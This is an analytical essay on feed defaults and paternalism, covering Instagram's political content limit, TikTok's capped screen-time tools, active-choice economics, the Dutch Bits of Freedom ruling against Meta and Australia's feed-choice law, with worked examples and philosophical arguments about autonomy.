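Before launching its Take a Break reminder, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it, and internal documents show that the company expected no effect on time spent or revenue. In a separate survey of Instagram users in nine countries, 38% felt they had spent more time on the app than they liked. A company that makes a tool optional when it expects 99% of people to ignore it comes close to deciding for them that they won't have it.

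Small controls over the feed may also go mostly unused. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 0.029% of users pressed Instagram's "Not Interested" button, which tells the ranking system what a person doesn't want to see. Many people who never press it may be content with their feeds, so this figure is weaker evidence of a problem than the unused breaks.

TikTok also limited how effective its tools could be. Its leadership initially required that new screen-time features reduce use by no more than 5%, even among minors and people who used the app excessively. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the heaviest tenth of users spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok. A 5% cut from 242 minutes is 12 minutes, which leaves 3 hours and 50 minutes. In TikTok's tests, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

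A tool can be on for nearly everyone and still change little. Users can dismiss a reminder, and TikTok found that 91% watched less than five seconds of its videos suggesting a break. A filter hides posts even if the user does nothing, so the default probably matters more for filters than for reminders.

### Instagram's limit on political content

Meta's limit on political recommendations was a filter of this kind. In mid-March 2024, the company began applying it to the Explore page, the short videos called Reels, suggested accounts and recommendations in the main feed. Turning it off took four taps from a user's profile page, as WHYY explained, so effort was a small obstacle compared with not knowing about the limit. Meta did not notify users, according to *Meta’s Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024), a report by the American campaign group Accountable Tech.

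People on both the left and the right who did find the setting complained about it. The Washington Examiner quoted the attorney Scott Hechinger, who objected that his default was "to censor", and the conservative commentator Tomi Lahren, who saw it as an attempt to filter out conservative voices. In April more than 200 creators signed an open letter from Accountable Tech asking Meta to apply the limit only to users who chose it.

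Meta gave two reasons for the default. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the company wanted to respect "each person's appetite" for political content. In June he told Bloomberg, "We don't think it's our place to amplify political news" (Prithvi Iyer, *Report Finds Meta's Approach to Political Content Reduces Reach for Activist Accounts*, 2024). The first reason is about what users want, so evidence about users could refute it. The second is about what sort of company Meta wants to be, so it would hold even if most users wanted political recommendations. It also isn't paternalistic, because it isn't a claim about what is good for users.

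On June 26, 2024, the day before the first presidential debate, users who had turned the limit off found it on again. Some switched it off a second time, but it came back on whenever they reopened the app. Andy Stone, Meta's communications director, called this an error. While this lasted, users who had chosen to turn the limit off had the same limit on their feeds as people who had never heard of the setting.

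Accountable Tech tried to measure the effect on political accounts, using figures for March 8 to May 24 shared by five of them: Hillary Clinton, the Human Rights Campaign, GLAAD, Feminist and the voter registration group Field Team 6. For each account, it divided the number of people reached each week by the number of items posted. It then fitted a trend line and expressed the weekly fall as a share of the first week's figure. The average fall was 6.5% a week, which gives the headline figure of 65% over ten weeks.

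Fortune (2024) described the study as among the first to put a number on the policy's effects. But the 65% fall it reported is not a reliable estimate of those effects, although the accounts may well have lost many readers because of the policy. The study had no comparison group, such as cookery accounts of a similar size, so a general decline in reach that spring could explain some or all of the fall. Its starting point was a single week, which may have been unusually good. It also counted stories and reels together with ordinary posts, so an account that began posting more short-lived stories could have seen its average fall without losing any of its audience. Accountable Tech was campaigning against the default at the time.

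A randomised experiment can separate the effects of the policy from those of everything else that happened that year. Derksen's *Effects of Political Content Recommendations on Instagram* describes one in which researchers randomly assigned Instagram users to turn political recommendations back on. Over several months of the election campaign, the researchers surveyed participants on what they knew about politics, how politics made them feel and how satisfied they were with Instagram. They also tracked how the setting changed what appeared in the feed, Reels and Explore.

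This design tests Meta's explanation more directly than any count of lost readers. If people who got political recommendations back liked Instagram less, the limit probably suited them, and the opposite result would suggest it didn't. They might also learn more but enjoy the app less, which would mean the default had made Instagram more pleasant but left them less informed. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Derksen and Guess among earlier work in which Facebook and Instagram increased people's political engagement. Greater engagement could matter a lot to a democracy, but users could become more engaged without being glad of it.

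When Meta reversed its default limit on political recommendations in January 2025, people who wanted them no longer had to look for a setting, and people who wanted to avoid them now did. The ranking may show little politics to users who ignore it, which would reduce the effect on some people. Meta had defended the limit by pointing to what users wanted, and their wishes probably didn't reverse in less than a year. If they didn't, one of the two defaults suited fewer people than the other would have. Meta could not have found out which one by counting the people who left the setting alone, because hardly anyone changes a setting they don't know about.

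### When is it better to ask?

Meta could instead have made every user choose between two buttons before continuing. Economists call this active choice. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had unintentionally used it for pensions. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Only 5% didn't return it, even though there was no penalty and they simply stayed out of the plan. The company then replaced the form with a telephone line that employees could call to join.

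Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher under the old system, which required employees to choose. They also immediately chose savings rates that later recruits took up to 30 months to reach. This suggests that many later recruits had wanted to save all along but kept putting it off. The two groups were similar in age and pay, though Carroll and colleagues could not separate the effect of having to choose from that of the change from paper to telephone.

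In Carroll and colleagues' model, people delay for two reasons. The effort of changing a setting varies from day to day, so it can be sensible to wait for an easier day. People also give too much weight to the present, so they may put the task off again when that day comes. Carroll and colleagues judge each system by what people would want without this bias, much as Kleinberg and colleagues give priority to what the reflective self wants. Active choice works best when people need very different things and are strongly inclined to procrastinate. A default is better when most people need the same thing, or when they know too little to choose well.

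On a hypothetical platform with 1,000 users, 600 would, on reflection, want a filter for posts about miracle cures and 400 would not. Only 5% of people with the wrong setting ever switch. If the filter starts on, 20 of the 400 who don't want it turn it off, which leaves 380 with the wrong setting. If it starts off, 30 of the 600 who want it turn it on, which leaves 570. If the platform makes everyone choose and 10% make a mistake, 100 people end up with the wrong setting: 60 who wanted the filter and 40 who did not.

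Counting how many people end up with the wrong setting treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that a user who wants a filter but doesn't have one loses 5 points of well-being, because she may buy a useless cure, while a user who has a filter she doesn't want loses 1. Suppose also that each person who makes a choice loses 0.1 points through the time and annoyance involved.

| System | People with the wrong setting | Loss from mistakes | Loss including the cost of choosing |
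|---|---|---|---|
| Filter starts on | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Filter starts off | 570 | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| Everyone chooses | 100 | 340 | 440 |

Active choice produces by far the fewest mistakes, and the smallest loss if choosing is free. Once each choice costs 0.1, it falls behind the default filter. Any cost above 0.04 would have reversed the order. (The few people who switch also spend some effort, but that adds only 2 or 3 points to either default.)

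The result is sensitive to the other assumptions too. This table changes one at a time and includes the cost of choosing.

| Change to the example | Loss if the filter starts on | Loss if everyone chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 440 |
| Going without a wanted filter costs 2 | 380 | 260 |
| 900 of the 1,000 users want the filter | 95 | 560 |
| 73% of people with the wrong setting switch | 108 | 440 |
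| 20% of people choose wrongly | 380 | 780 |

When nine users in ten want the filter, asking everyone mostly gives people chances to make mistakes. The row with 73% switching matches the average result in Jachimowicz and colleagues' yes-or-no studies, a gap of 27 percentage points. In the original example, 980 people have the filter if it starts on and 30 have it if it starts off. That gap of 95 points is much closer to the difference between TikTok's default and optional tools. A gap of 27 points would mean that 73% of the people who disliked their setting changed it, so a default filter would do little harm. This is why Carroll and colleagues' case for active choice depends on procrastination.

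The last row matters for the Instagram limit because Meta declined to clarify its broad description of political content. A user asked to choose would have had to guess whether the limit covered a post about a flooded road or a women's football team's pay dispute. Under the original assumptions, active choice does worse than the default filter once more than about 11% of people choose wrongly, even if choosing takes no time or effort. The error rate could easily be higher on a screen that people tap through in two seconds to reach their feeds, and White and colleagues' experiments suggest that hurried people would tend to accept the preselected option.

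Even so, asking users what they want seems to make more sense for politics than for miracle cures. People differ a great deal in how much political content they want, and a wrong setting in either direction usually does them little harm. Meta could have asked users once, with a few sample posts to show what the limit would hide. It couldn't do the same for every setting, because each question adds to the effort of choosing, and tired users make more mistakes.

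The result also depends on the assumed losses of 5 and 1. If a needlessly filtered user lost 5 and an unprotected one lost 1, the default filter would produce a loss of 1,900, compared with 570 for no filter and 360 for active choice. A platform could use surveys to help estimate these figures, but it could also choose them to suit the default it already prefers. Carroll and colleagues assume a planner who cares only about the people choosing, but TikTok's 5% ceiling also protected its advertising revenue. A company that counted only lost viewing time would leave the filter off.

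## Does the right to opt out make the choice the user's own?

Meta could answer critics of its Instagram limit by saying that anyone who wanted political recommendations could turn them back on. Thaler and Sunstein's defence of libertarian paternalism relies on opt-outs of this kind, since they hold that an institution may steer people for their own good as long as it leaves them free to choose otherwise. Whether that defence works depends largely on how free people are in practice. A Dutch court and the Australian Parliament have recently had to work out what a free choice of feed involves.

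### Thaler and Sunstein's argument

Thaler and Sunstein introduced the term in 2003 and gave the argument its best-known form in their book *Nudge* (2008). It has four steps:

1. People who arrange options for others can't avoid setting some default.
2. They should set the one that leaves people better off, "as judged by themselves".
3. Anyone who disagrees must be able to leave the default easily and at little cost.
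4. Whoever sets the default must be willing to defend it in public. Thaler and Sunstein take this publicity condition from the philosopher John Rawls.

Feeds need a default, but a critic can still object to Meta judging what is good for her, because Meta could instead go by what most users request or ask each user what they want.

The phrase "as judged by themselves" is meant to keep the people who set defaults from imposing their own values. It works well for a man who has given up gambling and whose app hides betting tips unless he asks for them. He wanted to avoid the tips before the app hid them, so his judgment doesn't depend on the default. The standard is harder to apply to political posts. A woman who follows elections closely might have objected when Instagram limited them in March 2024. A year later, she might be used to a feed of recipes and holiday photographs and say she was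 content. She might also have been content if Meta had left the politics in. When users come to approve of whichever default they are given, we can't use their approval to tell which default is better.

Anyone who knew about the Instagram limit could easily opt out of it, but Click-Gap had no setting of its own. A reader who wanted the village newsletter back could switch to the chronological feed, but then she would lose the ranking of everything else. A libertarian paternalist should therefore find Click-Gap harder to defend than the Instagram limit, even if few readers would have missed the links it demoted.

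The publicity condition rules out some policies that do give users a choice. TikTok's users could turn its screen-time features on or off, but it is hard to imagine the company explaining to parents that it would not let those features reduce use by more than 5%. Meta's public defence of the Instagram limit probably meets the condition as Thaler and Sunstein state it, even though the company did not notify the people whose feeds it changed. For feeds, it seems reasonable to also require that users can find out inside the app that a filter is on and what kind of content it holds back.

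The condition also restrains a company less than it restrains a government, because citizens who dislike the public explanation can vote the government out, while users can only leave the platform.

### Hidden opt-outs and steering without reasons

Suppose a hotel adds a €2 charity donation to every bill without telling guests, but removes it for anyone who asks. Guests are free to refuse only in the sense that nobody would stop them. Critics say the same of opt-outs that users don't notice, and TikTok's little-known screen-time tools lend this criticism some support.

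A defender can reply that many guests would happily have given the €2, which may be true, but the hotel can't cite the unchanged bills as evidence. The complaint would mostly disappear if the hotel printed the donation on the bill with a box to cross out. The objection therefore applies only when the opt-out is hidden.

Another objection is that a default demotion, unlike a warning label, changes what a user reads without giving her anything to consider. It would work equally well if the reasons behind it were bad. Someone who cares about autonomy may dislike this even when the result is good for her.

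Email spam filters also sort people's messages without consulting them, yet few people complain. They want spam filtered out, and they can check the spam folder if they suspect a mistake. Social media feeds have no such folder, but a platform could show a user the posts it had demoted in her feed that week and let her decide whether she agreed. She would be judging those choices after the fact, but nobody could review 500 candidate posts before each visit.

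### The hypernudge

The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that steering by software can differ in kind from the examples Thaler and Sunstein use. A cafeteria that puts fruit at the front shows every customer the same counter, which doesn't change while they decide. Yeung's "hypernudge" is personalized and keeps changing. The software observes how each person responds, adjusts what they see next, and uses data from millions of others to improve its guesses. Yeung doubts that the usual remedy, telling people about the system and asking for their agreement, can deal with this.

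Suppose a woman turns off recommendations, and the platform prompts her once a week to turn them back on. If each prompt has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that she has given in after n weeks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 90% in 45 weeks. If the platform learns which prompts work on people like her and raises each prompt's chance to 10%, it needs only 22 weeks. Each prompt looks harmless on Thaler and Sunstein's terms because she can refuse it with one tap. But she sees only one prompt at a time, and the campaign as a whole is much harder to resist.

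Personal steering can be kinder than a uniform default when the platform is trying to find out what a user wants. If it has good evidence that she wants politics and her neighbour doesn't, treating them differently gives both what they want. This doesn't justify steering meant to change her mind, but the two can look alike from the outside.

Yeung's objection applies more strongly to the ordinary engagement feed than to most protective defaults. Meta could describe its limit on political recommendations in one sentence, and two users could compare their experiences and find that it treated them the same. Neither is possible with a ranking that adapts to each person. The objection also complicates the case for personalised demotion, which is meant to follow a user's wishes but is harder for her, a journalist or a regulator to inspect. When Meta replaced its common rule for borderline posts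 with personal estimates in 2023, it made its treatment of those posts somewhat harder to inspect.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, imposes legal duties that address several of these worries. Three of its articles apply to feeds.

| Article | Which platforms | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Most online platforms | Avoid designs that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to decide freely, often called dark patterns |
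| 27 | Most online platforms | Explain the main factors in their ranking and, where there is more than one kind of feed, let users choose and change it at any time |
| 38 | Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling |

A platform ranks a profiled feed using data about the individual user's behaviour. Article 38 gives Instagram users an alternative. Article 27(3) requires the switch to be directly and easily accessible from the part of the app where the ranking happens. A setting six menus away does not meet that standard, even if a help page explains how to reach it.

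None of these articles makes the unprofiled feed the default. A platform may start everyone on the profiled feed and keep them there until they opt out, so the law has roughly the structure that Thaler and Sunstein recommend, with stricter rules about the opt-out.

Article 38 also gives European users a way to opt out of profiling, but it may not let them opt out of protective demotions. A demotion that applies to everyone uses no data about the individual reader, so a platform could rank an unprofiled feed by popularity, keep demoting the village newsletter in it, and still comply.

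### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram offered an unprofiled feed in the Netherlands, but switched users back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section. In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* lists the organisation's four complaints: the option was hard to find, the apps kept reverting to the profiled feed, users could not make their choice permanent, and anyone who chose the unprofiled feed lost access to some essential functions of the app.

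The reversion can make an easy opt-out burdensome. If switching takes two taps, doing it once requires little effort, but a user who opens the app ten times a day and has to switch each time would need 7,300 taps a year. She will probably give up long before then, and Meta's records would show that she had returned to the profiled feed.

Bits of Freedom used a fast-track procedure because the Netherlands was about to hold parliamentary elections. On October 2, 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. It held that users' freedom to choose how a platform selects their information is fundamental to gathering information freely, which matters especially before an election.

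The court's central argument is that opening the Reels tab is a decision to watch short videos, not a decision to change feeds. Opening the tab and choosing the unprofiled feed are both deliberate acts, but the court didn't find it plausible that a user who opens the tab means to cancel her earlier choice. Meta's design treated opening the tab as a change of mind even though there were other explanations for it, much as an engagement ranking treats a click as approval.

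The court added that having to choose again each time "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy", which it also considered contrary to Article 25. Choosing more often does not give people more autonomy if their choices don't last. A woman who has to tell a waiter before every course that she is vegetarian, because he keeps bringing her chicken, does not gain autonomy by repeating herself.

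The judges ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when she changes sections or closes the app, and to put the switch where she can easily reach it. They cited as a model the comments section in Meta's own apps, where a user can change the order of comments with a tap.

Meta argued that any order should expire after the elections that month, because the matter would then no longer be urgent. It also said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri infers that the company didn't intend to comply. That may be too strong, since lawyers often make arguments that don't fit together well. But if the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired about five months before Meta was ready to carry it out. Meta made the changes by January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling and six days after an extended deadline. Around 4% of users still had the old version in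 mid-March, which Meta attributed to technical problems.

Meta appealed, but the day before the hearing it withdrew all its objections except the procedural ones. On March 10, 2026 the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty for disobeying it to €10 million. By May 21 Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reconsider the facts. The case was still pending when Fabbri assessed it, after the European Commission had issued its July 2026 preliminary findings on Meta's addictive design.

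The ruling covers only Dutch users. According to Fabbri, an Instagram user in Maastricht keeps the feed she chose, while one across the border in Liège has the version that Bits of Freedom complained about. If Meta wins, the Maastricht user could be returned to that version. Meta says the European Commission and EU-level regulators should decide such questions, not national courts. But the DSA allows private lawsuits, and the Commission had published no official interpretation of Article 27(3), so without the Dutch case users would still be waiting for an interpretation.

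The court made the opt-out persist for users who look for it, but those who never look still get the profiled feed without having been asked whether they want it.

### Australia's notice to every user

On September 8, 2026, Australia's Labor government published a draft law, the Digital Duty of Care Bill, together with a plan described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026). Social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, either personalised recommendations or only posts from the friends and creators they follow. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised people over 16 "genuine and enduring choice", according to the Associated Press' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026).

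Parliament passed the law on November 25. *Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026) reports votes of 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. The law's duty of care covers much more than feeds. After a 12-month transition, it will require online services, including games and chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm.

The default matters because many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but open on recommendations every time. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) gives the example of someone who follows a local football club for its fixtures and also watches a few clips of foreign clubs. Only following the club is an explicit request to hear from it again, yet the clips may fill her opening screen on Saturday when she wants the kick-off time. Under the Australian plan, if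 she picks the following feed on Friday, the app should still open on it on Saturday.

Anika Wells, the communications minister, said users would be able to make the choice "over and over", according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*. This doesn't conflict with the Dutch court's reasoning, as long as users can change their minds whenever they like and the app doesn't make them confirm a choice they have already made.

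The plan leaves platforms a lot of discretion over the "following" feed. As GeekRadar notes, choosing this feed determines which accounts the posts come from, but not their order or what data the app collects. A platform could still put a friend's angriest posts at the top. One academic quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) doubts that the scheme will necessarily increase users' agency, because it gives them control over only one part of a much larger system. Harm also comes from peers, online communities and users' own choices.

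### What happens to a user who ignores the notice?

Some users will swipe the notification away without reading it. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 250 choose the feed of accounts they follow, 350 choose recommendations and 400 don't respond.

| What the platform does about the 400 | Users with the following feed | Users with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them on recommendations | 250 | 750 |
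| Moves them to the following feed | 650 | 350 |
| Makes them answer before continuing, and they divide like the others | 417 | 583 |

People who don't answer outnumber each of the two groups who do, so the rule for them decides the most feeds. That rule also determines whether Australia has an opt-out system, an opt-in system or active choice.

Journalists have described Australia's legislation on algorithmic feeds in different ways. The Nightly reported in September that the draft fell short of the mandatory non-algorithmic default that the Greens and safety advocates had wanted. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* that the planned laws would make non-algorithmic feeds the default. After the vote, Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, called the measure a right to opt out.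 According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, the government instead spoke of "user empowerment tools" that provide both options.

Section 26 of the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) allows the minister to require particular services to provide particular tools. It defines these as tools that let a user manage how design features work for her, for example by controlling what kind of content the service recommends. The section doesn't mention a notification or specify which feed a user gets if she does nothing.

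The draft doesn't separate the two feeds very clearly either. Under its definition, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can use any information associated with a user's account to select material and show it to her. Her list of followed accounts is such information, so the definition, read literally, also covers a following feed and will need to be more precise.

According to GeekRadar, the vote gave the minister powers to specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work, and the department is consulting on rules to do so. If so, what happens to the 400 depends on those rules rather than on the vote. The government's deal with the Greens to pass the law does not seem to have settled it. The Point's *Big Tech faces billion-dollar fines and lawsuits under sweeping safety reforms* (2026) lists what the Greens obtained, including higher fines, a right for individuals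 to sue, rules against addictive design and an independent ombudsman, but the list does not include an opt-in feed.

Making people answer before they continue would best fit Albanese's statement that the policy gives control to people and not to the government, but it would also produce some careless answers. If the rules allow people to ignore the notice, the minister will have to choose a default for them, and should explain that choice as openly as a platform would have to.

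### The case for opt-in

An opt-in rule would require platforms to get a user's explicit consent before showing her an algorithmic feed, as Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* explains. The best-known campaign for such a rule is Fix Our Feeds, which the Australian group Teach Us Consent began in 2025. The group wanted apps to open on chronological posts from followed accounts, with any "discover" feed based on what is broadly popular, not on the user's past behaviour. More than 15,000 Australians supported the campaign, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026).

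One argument for an opt-in rule is inertia. Most of the experts Pearlman (2026) consulted for *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred opt-in, though they expected it to provoke a fiercer reaction from the companies. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, worried about how many people would opt out after years of passive scrolling. If most people keep the default feed, a right to opt out does little for those who would be better off with another one. This libertarian paternalist argument needs evidence that the following feed would suit them. The experiments from 2020 give it mixed support at best, since a chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased posts from untrustworthy sources.

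The campaign's founder, Chanel Contos, makes a different argument. She told Channel 4 News that the aim is to bring autonomy "back into the hands of individuals and away from big tech". On this view, a company should ask people before it studies their behaviour and uses the results to decide what they see, even if they would enjoy the outcome. This requirement isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't depend on a judgement about what is good for them. Doctors must likewise ask before operating, even if the operation would help.

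An opponent could answer that nobody consented to the following feed either, so a default without consent is unavoidable. But the two defaults are not quite equivalent, because a user has done something to request posts from the accounts she follows, whereas she may not know which pauses and clicks produced her recommendations. This argument is weaker for an app like TikTok, which many people open to watch videos by strangers. With a following feed, a new user who follows nobody would see an empty screen. Opening such an app could reasonably count as a request for recommendations, and a feed of popular videos would be a poor substitute for a user with a less common interest, such as beekeeping.

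Adam Mosseri has opposed aspects of the Australian proposal, according to Hutchinson. Large platforms defend recommendations by saying they match people with their interests. One platform told Channel 4 News that its system also recommends less borderline material and promotes more authoritative sources on news and health. This defence fits the evidence that a ranked feed can reduce some kinds of bad content, but it supports offering the ranked feed rather than making it the default. If users value the matching as much as the companies say, most should accept it when asked.

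Platforms, however, have a commercial reason to discourage people from opting out. Ellese Ferdinands, a social media specialist at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that people who opt out will spend less time on the apps and that revenue could fall. She also expects platforms to try to get around the rule. A company might, for example, label one button in the notice "Keep my personalised experience" and the other "See less". Rules that require a choice but not neutral wording would allow this. An independent body to oversee the option, as Hoda suggests, would help more here than another setting.

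### Is a choice of feed censorship?

Australia's conservative opposition voted against the law. McGuirk reports that its leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, a statement on the September draft, objected to giving politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech, news and political debate.

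The draft gave them grounds for this. It listed kinds of seriously harmful material that platforms would have to deal with, such as threats of violence and encouragement of self-harm, and let the minister add anything she was satisfied "may cause serious harm". Labor removed that power in October after the Greens also objected, so that only Parliament could add to the list, according to The Queenslander's *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown* (2026).

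The fines give platforms another reason for caution. After the Greens' amendments, a company that breaches the duty can be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. For Meta that could mean about $10 billion, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026), hundreds of times the maximum that the Dutch court can impose. David Brat, the US ambassador, argued that vaguely defined harms and penalties of this size would push platforms to censor lawful speech. A platform unsure whether a post about drug use counts as encouragement has little to lose by hiding it to avoid the risk of a large fine.

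These complaints concern the duty to prevent harm. The choice of feed removes no posts. A user who picks the following feed has only declined to be shown strangers' posts, and she can still search for anything on the platform. Albanese made a similar reply in October, quoted by Smalley, saying that Australians can now "decide themselves" what they see instead of someone in the United States deciding for them.

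His reply works for people who choose. An opt-in default is more open to objection because a legal rule would then reduce the audience of every small publisher who depends on recommendations. The editor of the village newsletter would lose readers who might have discovered her through a ranked feed, most of whom would not have decided against reading her. In a public comment in September, the US Embassy objected specifically to "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". A government can reasonably answer that nobody has a right to be recommended to strangers and that the platform's own default also creates winners and losers, but it should admit that its rule chooses between them too.

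The law also leaves the minister some influence over feeds. The September draft required her to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, before adding harms or exempting services, but not before making rules on user empowerment tools. The law firm Mallesons headed its discussion of the draft "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way". A minister would have little scope for censorship if she could only require platforms to offer a choice, but somewhat more if she could also decide which feed counts as the alternative and who gets it automatically. Those decisions therefore deserve at least as much outside scrutiny as an exemption for a small website.

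### The campaign reaches the UK

In December 2026 Teach Us Consent began pressing the British government for an opt-in rule. Channel 4 News lists its supporters as former prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand, the children's charity Plan International UK, the men's health charity Movember, and Equimundo, which works to prevent violence. Teach Us Consent considers the Australian law consistent with its own approach. The law's notice is consistent with that approach, but its default will be only if the Australian rules give people who don't respond a feed of the accounts they follow.

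The British campaign relies heavily on harm to others. A government-funded centre on violence against women and girls judged it "highly likely" that algorithms had significantly influenced a rise in online misogyny over the past three years. If so, the reasons for an opt-in rule go beyond the user's own good. But the rule addresses that harm only indirectly, since a young man who likes misogynistic videos can opt in, and his classmates will still be affected. Contos's argument from autonomy requires letting him opt in. Campaigners who care mainly about the classmates would need another measure, such as demoting the videos for everyone.

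In a poll that the group commissioned, 90% of 1,966 British adults were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health, and 88.5% about content that promotes hostility towards women and girls. These figures measure concern about what other people see, not how many adults would give up their own recommendations. A person can enjoy her own feed and still worry about a 13-year-old's. The government replied to the campaign by pointing to its planned social media ban for under-16s, which would leave adults' feeds as they are.

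## What is lost when a well-meaning company decides?

Suppose a protective filter hides invented health stories and leaves most users better off, and anyone can turn it off permanently with one tap. Some philosophers would still object to the company deciding for its users, though they disagree about why. The decision might be insulting, or it might weaken people's control over their own lives. It might also be objectionable simply because the company has so much power, however it uses that power. Several of these objections apply more strongly to the ordinary engagement feed than to the filter.

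### Is a protective default insulting?

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a paternalist substitutes their own judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide, because they think their own judgment is better. (Donohue's "sphere of legitimate agency" is Shiffrin's phrase.) On this view, the problem is the paternalist's attitude, so it remains even when the outcome is good. If a friend orders your dinner because he thinks you choose badly, you can resent him even if you enjoy the food.

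The philosopher Jonathan Quong develops a similar thought into an argument about equality, which Turner (2024) sets out and rejects in *Paternalism at a Distance*. A paternalist acts because she believes that someone's reasoning, willpower or control over his emotions isn't good enough to look after his own interests. Quong argues that acting on this belief denies the person's status as a free and equal citizen, and that this is a loss even when the benefits outweigh it. His objection applies even when nobody is restricted, so he also objects to a state subsidising visits to a nature park because it thinks people won't otherwise learn to appreciate one. Letting users opt out of a protective default with one tap would therefore not satisfy him.

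Turner replies that everyone makes mistakes about their own good, so pointing one out doesn't imply that a person can't reason. Two people can also be moral equals without being equally good at choosing a pension or spotting a forged photograph. In Turner's view, the real danger is to social status, because people may look down on anyone they see as needing help. Fox (2019) similarly warns that well-meant interference can undermine the standing of the person it is supposed to help.

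Turner, writing about states, argues that a general law such as a seat-belt rule doesn't insult anyone in particular because the legislators have no particular person in mind. The same seems true of a rule that demotes posts for every user, including the engineers who wrote it. But a platform can single people out much more easily than a legislature can. Suppose it predicts from a man's clicks that he is gullible, and hides health rumours from him but not from his sister. This may suit him better than a general rule, but it rests on a low opinion of him, and he would have reason to be embarrassed if she found out. Predicting that he prefers football to gardening implies nothing bad about him. So personalising a filter makes it more respectful if the platform is estimating the user's wishes, but can make it more insulting if the platform is estimating his weaknesses.

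A company can also reply that its default reflects users' limited time, not their poor judgment. A user might have ten minutes and 500 posts the feed could show, and checking one claim about a new drug could take the full ten minutes. Even a doctor couldn't check every post in that time, so filtering out fabrications for her doesn't imply that she is a poor judge of them.

This reply works better for false stories than for clickbait. A reader can tell without any research that an article about a faded film star will waste her time. If she clicks anyway, a platform that hides such articles is judging her willpower. But many people already doubt their own willpower, including those who set limits on their own phones in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, and it isn't very insulting for a platform to agree with them.

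Lack of time also no longer explains the filtering once a user has looked at what it hides and decided that she wants it. If the company keeps hiding it for her own good, it must think she has decided badly, which fits Quong's description. The one-tap opt-out prevents this by letting her turn the filter off, which she can't do with a fixed demotion.

Turner accepts one more ground for suspicion, which is that people in power often hold others in contempt. A government with paternalistic policies should therefore give citizens reason to believe that it respects them. It seems fair to ask the same of platforms. TikTok offered people tools for spending less time on the app while its leadership limited how much time the tools could save, which does little to suggest respect for users who wanted to cut down.

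### Autonomy without a manipulator

Quong doesn't base his case on autonomy, partly because he thinks an argument from autonomy would permit too much paternalism. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, replies that such an argument would permit only weak interventions within strict limits. The autonomy argument also fits feeds better than Quong's, because a feed can affect a user's autonomy even if nobody at the company has any opinion of her.

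Critics often accuse platforms of manipulation. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) thinks this charge is hard to prove, because manipulation usually requires an intention and it is unclear who has one. It is controversial whether an algorithm can intend anything, each employee may truthfully deny having planned the result, and companies control their public statements too carefully to reveal much. Graff compares the wrong to negligence instead. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on its tenants, the company is at fault whatever it intended. Likewise, he argues that, other things being equal, online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could have refrained.

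In his example, Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One evening her feed shows her friends' party photographs, and she begins to feel her own life is dull. Then it shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. The algorithm showed it then because people like Alice tend to click at such moments.

Graff sets two conditions for an autonomous life, both of which people meet to a greater or lesser degree:

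- **Responding to reasons:** a person must be able, often enough, to act on considerations that really do count in favour of what she does. Someone who acts on a fake news story fails to do this, because a falsehood doesn't count in favour of anything.
- **Coherence:** her decisions must fit, often enough, with her own commitments and plans. Alice may have a perfectly good reason to go to the concert. But if her feed keeps catching her on insecure evenings, she will never learn French, and the way she spends her time will no longer reflect what she decided.

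Meeting the first condition doesn't guarantee the second. Facebook has a feature that explains why a user is seeing an advertisement. A similar notice might help Alice consider whether she really wants livelier evenings, but she would read it in the mood the photographs had put her in.

Each condition can fail because of a person's circumstances or because she loses the necessary abilities. Graff applies this scheme to engagement-driven feeds, and the last column of the table extends it to protective ones.

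| Threat to autonomy | Engagement-driven feed | Protective feed |
|---|---|---|
| She takes a false reason for a real one | An invented story looks like news | Less likely, unless the filter hides a true story that would have corrected her |
| She becomes worse at recognising reasons | Heavy use may harm attention and memory | She may get less practice at judging sources |
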